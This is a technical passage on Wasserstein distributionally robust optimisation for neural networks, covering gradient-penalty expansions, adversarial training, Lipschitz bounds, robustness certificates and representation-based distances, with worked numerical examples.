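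worst-case expected loss ≈ average loss + ρ · (average of g_i^k)^(1/k), where 1/r + 1/k = 1.

The best distances are proportional to g_i^(k−1). Suppose four samples have slopes g_i of 1, 1, 1 and 5:

| Order | Distance moved by the first three | Distance moved by the fourth | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38ρ | 1.89ρ | 2.65ρ |
| 3 | 0.66ρ | 1.47ρ | 2.32ρ |
| Infinity | ρ | ρ | 2ρ |

The ground norm determines each slope, and the order determines how the penalty combines them. At order 2 the penalty is the root mean square of the slopes, and at order infinity it is their average.

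This argument ignores curvature, and it considers only adversaries who move whole samples a short way. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, deal with both gaps using strong duality. Here is the proof at order 2. Suppose that when a sample moves a distance t, its loss never differs from the linear estimate by more than Ht². Then φ_λ exceeds the current loss by at most the largest value of

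g_i t + Ht² − λt²,

which is g_i²/(4(λ − H)) when λ is above H. Let G be the root mean square of the slopes. Averaging over the samples and choosing the best λ gives an upper bound of

average loss + ρG + Hρ².

In the other direction, moving each sample by ρg_i/G raises the expected loss by at least ρG − Hρ², so the true worst case is within Hρ² of the expansion.

For a linear model, the gradient of the loss is a multiple of w, so g_i is the slope of L at sample i times ‖w‖_p. With squared loss, g_i is 2|e_i|‖w‖_p and the order-2 penalty becomes 2ρ‖w‖_p√MSE. This penalty is the cross term of the exact formula, and the expansion omits only ρ²‖w‖_p². In the earlier example with five samples and an infinity-norm metric, the expansion gives 5.60 and the exact worst case is 5.76.

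### When the expansion holds

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2022) extends the result to losses that are neither convex nor smooth everywhere. For smooth losses whose gradients don't grow too fast, the error is of order ρ² when r is at least 2, and of order ρ^r when r is between 1 and 2. The paper shows that the second rate cannot be improved, using an example in which all the data sit at zero and the loss is x^r for non-negative x. The gradient there is zero, but the worst-case loss is ρ^r.

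Many networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Their slope jumps at zero, so a perturbation can push a sample across this kink, where the gradient is different. The error therefore also depends on how many samples lie within about ρ of a kink, and Gao and colleagues assume that the data do not concentrate there. Their example is a two-layer network with "leaky" ReLU units, which keep a small slope below zero. With order 2, a Euclidean metric and a radius proportional to 1/√n, the error shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, while the penalty shrinks like 1/√n. But their error bound grows with the number of inputs and hidden units, so for a large network the theorem may guarantee accuracy only at tiny radii.

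Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) show in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* that, near ρ = 0, the lowest achievable worst-case loss rises with ρ at a rate equal to the smallest gradient penalty among the models that minimise the average loss. Their theorem covers orders strictly between 1 and infinity and any data distribution with enough finite moments. As stated, it excludes the infinity and l1 ground norms because it requires the norm on gradients to be strictly convex.

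They also calculate how the fitted parameters move. For linear regression with uncorrelated features of mean zero and variance 1, a small radius shifts every nonzero weight towards zero by ρ√MSE under the infinity norm. Under the Euclidean norm, it multiplies all the weights by 1 − ρ√MSE/‖w‖₂. In a simulation with 2,000 observations and 10 features, the infinity-norm approximation closely matched the exact solution. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) adds an explicit formula for the second-order term.

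Order 1 needs separate treatment because even a tiny ball lets the adversary send a sliver of mass far away, where the gradient at the starting point is irrelevant. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with data spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the loss max(0, θx − θ + 1)², whose steepest slope is 2θ. At ρ = 0.02, their formulas give:

| θ | ρ times the steepest slope | Actual rise in expected loss |
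|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.117 |

Only points close to 1 can gain loss at nearly the steepest rate, and the adversary runs out of them. Under mild conditions, the rise is provably at least a fixed fraction of this upper limit. The rise equals the limit if the data can take any value and the loss approaches its steepest slope far from the data, even if the loss isn't convex. A network may not meet the second condition, since it may be steepest between two classes in the middle of the data.

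### Penalising the gradient

The expansion suggests training a network on its average loss plus ρ times the chosen average of the gradient norms. Gao and colleagues noted in 2017 that deep-learning researchers were already using such penalties as heuristics. They used the result to regularise image-generating networks.

With an infinity-norm metric, the penalty is the l1 norm of each gradient. This favours sparse weights in a linear model but only sparse gradients in a network. Sparse gradients are a weaker condition because the network can rely on a few pixels in one image and a few others in the next, even if none of its weights are zero.

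A small gradient at the training points does not guarantee a robust network. Suppose a classifier has a margin of 10 on an image, and the margin falls by 50 for each unit the image moves in the worst direction. The logistic loss is almost flat at a margin of 10, so its gradient norm is only about 0.002. At order infinity with ρ = 0.3, the expansion predicts a rise in loss of 0.0007, but moving the image 0.3 units in the worst direction lowers the margin to −5 and raises the loss to about 5. Training can therefore reduce the gradient penalty by making the network more confident on the training data, without making it more robust.

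Squared loss has a similar problem. Its gradient is proportional to the residual, so the first-order penalty is zero for every network that fits the training data exactly, however erratic the network is between the training points.

One remedy is to penalise gradients at other points too. In *Scenario-based Regularization*, Fonseca and Junca (2025) let the modeller choose these points, which may include adverse cases absent from the data. They show that this is equivalent to a Wasserstein problem with a modified loss and a ball that depends on the decision. Their tests cover stock ordering and investment portfolios, where penalising sensitivity at past crises improved results in the tail. For an image classifier, the modeller could add foggy or badly lit photographs, but would have to anticipate those conditions.

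### Adversarial training as an order-infinity ball

Adversarial training replaces each training input with a harmful perturbation of it and trains on the result. As Gao and colleagues note, the problem it tries to solve is the order-infinity Wasserstein problem with exact labels:

min over network weights of (1/n) Σ max over ‖Δ‖_q ≤ ρ of loss(x_i + Δ, y_i).

The simplest method approximates the inner maximum with one step based on the gradient. The ground norm determines the direction of the step. Suppose the gradient of the loss at an input is (4, −1, 2) and ρ = 0.1:

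| Ground norm | First-order worst move | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.70 |
| Euclidean | (0.087, −0.022, 0.044) | 0.46 |
| l1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.40 |

These steps are the best moves against a linear model, with the gradient in place of w. The infinity-norm step, called the fast gradient sign method, follows the signs of the gradient, while the Euclidean step follows the gradient itself. Stronger attacks take many small steps and pull the input back into the allowed region whenever it leaves.

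None of these searches is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding it is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so an algorithm that is efficient in all cases is unlikely to exist. The loss an attack achieves is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a network that withstands the attack may fail against a better one.

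A network that resists perturbations of its training inputs also needs to resist perturbations of new inputs. Gao and colleagues bound the gap between the worst-case losses on training and new inputs for small radii. Their bound depends on the flexibility of the class of networks, as is usual for such bounds, and also on ρ times the flexibility of the networks' slopes. If the class allows slopes that vary greatly from point to point, a network may resist perturbations of its training inputs but not of new ones.

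### Upper bounds from the layers' weights

A valid upper bound needs the steepest slope of the whole network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a function such as ReLU, which never increases the distance between two vectors. A layer can thus stretch a distance by at most its operator norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can lengthen a vector. The product of these norms bounds the Lipschitz modulus of the network's score, so for any order

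worst-case expected loss ≤ average loss + ρ · lip(L) · (product of the layers' operator norms).

If the hidden layers use the same norm as the inputs, the ground norm selects the matrix norm:

- The infinity norm gives the largest sum of absolute values in any row.
- The Euclidean norm gives the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm.
- The l1 norm gives the largest sum of absolute values in any column.

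With only one layer and one output, these reduce to ‖w‖₁, ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖_∞.

The product is usually too large. For example, a network whose score is the sum of two hidden units, max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − 3x₁), computes |3x₁ − x₂|.

| Ground norm | First layer's norm | Second layer's norm | Product | True modulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Euclidean | 4.47 | 1.41 | 6.32 | 3.16 |
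| l1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The bound is twice the true value in every row because it allows for both units being active at once, which never happens. In deeper networks such errors multiply. Passing the score through nine more blocks that each take an absolute value leaves it unchanged, since it is already non-negative, but the bound under the infinity norm grows from 8 to 4,096. A modeller who penalises this product will shrink harmless weights.

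A second source of slack is that the input direction one layer stretches most may produce an output that the next layer hardly stretches. Computing the exact modulus requires tracking both effects. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active, so its modulus is the largest dual norm of the gradient over all the patterns of active units that some input can produce. A network with 100 hidden units can have up to 2^100 such patterns.

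### Fixing the multiplier instead of the radius

Sinha and colleagues looked for a problem between these extremes that gives a guarantee but still takes little computation to solve. They fix the multiplier λ in the dual problem and minimise the average of φ_λ, using the Euclidean norm. If the loss has bounded curvature and λ is large enough, the loss minus λ times the squared distance has a single peak as a function of the perturbed input, so gradient ascent finds the true maximum. Training alternates between moving a sample to its peak and updating the network's weights at that point. It takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. ReLU units have kinks, so the guarantee requires smoother units.

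The radius comes out at the end. If the samples travel a root mean square distance of ρ̂, the perturbed sample is the worst distribution in the order-2 ball of that radius. The same λ also gives an upper bound at any other radius, known as a certificate:

worst-case expected loss ≤ λρ² + average of φ_λ.

The linear example with MSE = 4 and ‖w‖₂ = 3.16 shows how tight the certificate is. With λ = 110, the average of φ_λ is 4.4 and ρ̂ is 0.063.

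| Radius | Certificate | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.40 | 4.00 |
| 0.063 | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| 0.1 | 5.50 | 5.36 |
| 0.2 | 8.80 | 6.93 |

Sinha and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the bound also holds for distributions around the true one if an error term that shrinks like 1/√n is added. They acknowledge that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit it when plotting the certificate. In their main image experiment, the single-peak condition held for 98 per cent of the training images. For the rest, gradient ascent may have stopped at a lower peak, which could put the computed value below the true bound.

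Later work also fixes the multiplier or smooths the dual problem. Jian and Yang's preference training, for instance, fixes the multiplier for prompts. In *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026) leave the multiplier λ free and replace the maximum with a soft version that averages over random perturbations, giving the most harmful ones exponentially more weight. This makes the objective differentiable without searching for the maximum.

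Villuendas and colleagues apply the sampling method to traffic and network-design problems whose objective is convex in the decision, so their convergence results do not cover neural networks. Sampling would also work less well in high dimensions. In an image with 784 pixels, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/28 of its length along the gradient, so few perturbations come near the worst direction. The method can also run out of memory. For a graph with 350 edges, they estimate that drawing 10 perturbations for each of 100 samples means storing about 122 million numbers at every step.

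### Training under one norm and testing under another

Sinha and colleagues trained networks on the MNIST images of handwritten digits using a Euclidean cost, and attacked them with repeated gradient steps under both the Euclidean and the infinity norm. All the networks classified at least 99 per cent of unperturbed test images correctly. Every form of Euclidean adversarial training did better than ordinary training under both kinds of attack, and the penalised method was the most robust against small attacks. It matched or beat training against infinity-norm attacks while the perturbations were imperceptible, but did worse when they were large.

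Some resistance therefore transferred from the Euclidean norm to the infinity norm, at small radii, on an easy dataset. The geometry of the norms shows how much transfer is certain. If a network withstands every perturbation up to some size in one norm, it also withstands every ball of another norm that fits inside. For images with 784 pixels:

| Withstands all perturbations up to | Certain infinity-norm radius | Certain Euclidean radius | Certain l1 radius |
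|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in the infinity norm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 in the Euclidean norm | 0.071 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 in the l1 norm | 0.013 | 0.36 | 10 |

The first row gives the weakest resistance. A model that resists a change of 0.1 in every pixel at once may not resist a change of 0.2 in a single pixel. The second row includes turning any four pixels from black to white.

Beyond these radii, transfer depends on the network's gradients. To first order, an infinity-norm attack of size ρ raises the loss by ρ‖∇‖₁, where ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a Euclidean attack of the same size raises it by ρ‖∇‖₂. The ratio ‖∇‖₁/‖∇‖₂ lies between 1 and 28 here. If the gradient is spread evenly over 50 pixels, the ratio is about 7, so an infinity-norm attack of 0.05 raises the loss as much as a Euclidean attack of 0.35. If the gradient's entries look like normally distributed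 noise over the whole image, the ratio is about 22 and the equivalent Euclidean attack is 1.1. A modeller can measure this ratio on held-out images before running any attack. A high ratio is a warning that robustness from Euclidean training will not carry over to infinity-norm attacks, but a low ratio proves little, for the same reasons that a small gradient proves little.

To resist two norms at once, the modeller can let the adversary choose the more harmful of two perturbations for each sample, one with an infinity-norm allowance a and one with a Euclidean allowance b. The first-order penalty is then the average of

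max(a‖∇‖₁, b‖∇‖₂).

The corresponding transport cost is the smaller of ‖Δ‖_∞/a and ‖Δ‖₂/b, which isn't a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, raising every pixel by 0.1 has a cost of 1, as does raising one pixel by 0.8, but doing both has a cost of about 3.7. A network trained this way has no guarantee against the combination. Adding the two dual norms, as in the spam example, covers the combination too and gives a penalty of a‖∇‖₁ + b‖∇‖₂.

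### Distances between representations

All these norms compare images pixel by pixel, which is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. For example, if a white vertical line on a black background is 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels by 1, a Euclidean distance of 6.3. The average MNIST image is only 9.2 from a blank one. Adding noise of 0.1 to every pixel moves the image only 2.8, although most people would call the shift the smaller change.

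Gao and colleagues extend their expansion to ground metrics that are not norms, and two of their examples address this problem. In one, the distance between two images is itself a Wasserstein distance, which treats brightness as mass spread over the pixel grid. The shifted line is then one pixel's width from the original, and a line turned into a different shape is generally farther away. In the other, the data lie on a curved surface and the adversary must stay on it, so the penalty includes only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface. If realistic images form such a surface, the network needn't resist changes that would take an image off it.

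The surface of realistic images is unknown, so modellers may use a trained network to measure distance instead. An encoder φ turns each input into a vector, its representation, and the ground metric becomes ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖₂. Jian and Yang's transport cost for prompts is based on such a distance. If a classifier's score is w·φ(x), the linear theory applies with φ(x) as the input, and the order-1 penalty for the hinge or logistic loss is ρ‖w‖₂. This penalty may overstate the worst case, because some representations do not correspond to any real input.

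The encoder needs to stay fixed while the classifier trains. Otherwise, training can multiply every representation by 10 and divide w by 10, which leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to a tenth.

A more serious objection is that the encoder is also a neural network, and may be as fragile as the classifier it is meant to protect. Suppose that an invisible change to an image, 0.02 in Euclidean distance, moves its representation by 1. With ‖w‖₂ = 2, this can change the score by 2, enough to flip a prediction with a margin of 1.5. At order infinity, a ball of radius 0.5 in representation space excludes this change, because it counts as a large change of meaning under the metric. The classifier can therefore be correct everywhere in the ball and still misclassify an image that looks unchanged. The encoder can also make the opposite error and give two different objects the same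 representation. The distance between them is then zero, and a classifier that uses only the representation cannot tell them apart.

One remedy is to limit the encoder's Lipschitz modulus K. A ball of radius ρ in representation space contains every pixel perturbation up to ρ/K. In the example K is at least 50, so the guarantee covers pixel distances of at most 0.01, and proving even that requires an upper bound on K, which brings back the loose products of operator norms. Alternatively, the modeller can measure each perturbation by the smaller of its pixel and representation distances, after scaling each by its own allowance. Small pixel changes then still count as small even where they change the representation a lot.

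How much the fragility matters also depends on who is changing the inputs. A customer rephrases a question without looking for weaknesses in the encoder, and a distance that places paraphrases close together describes such changes better than any norm on characters or pixels. Jian and Yang tested this kind of change with synonyms, and prompt protection improved the smallest model's accuracy on that test. An attacker who can query the encoder would look for inputs whose representations change much more than their meaning, and the synonym test does not measure how well the model handles those.
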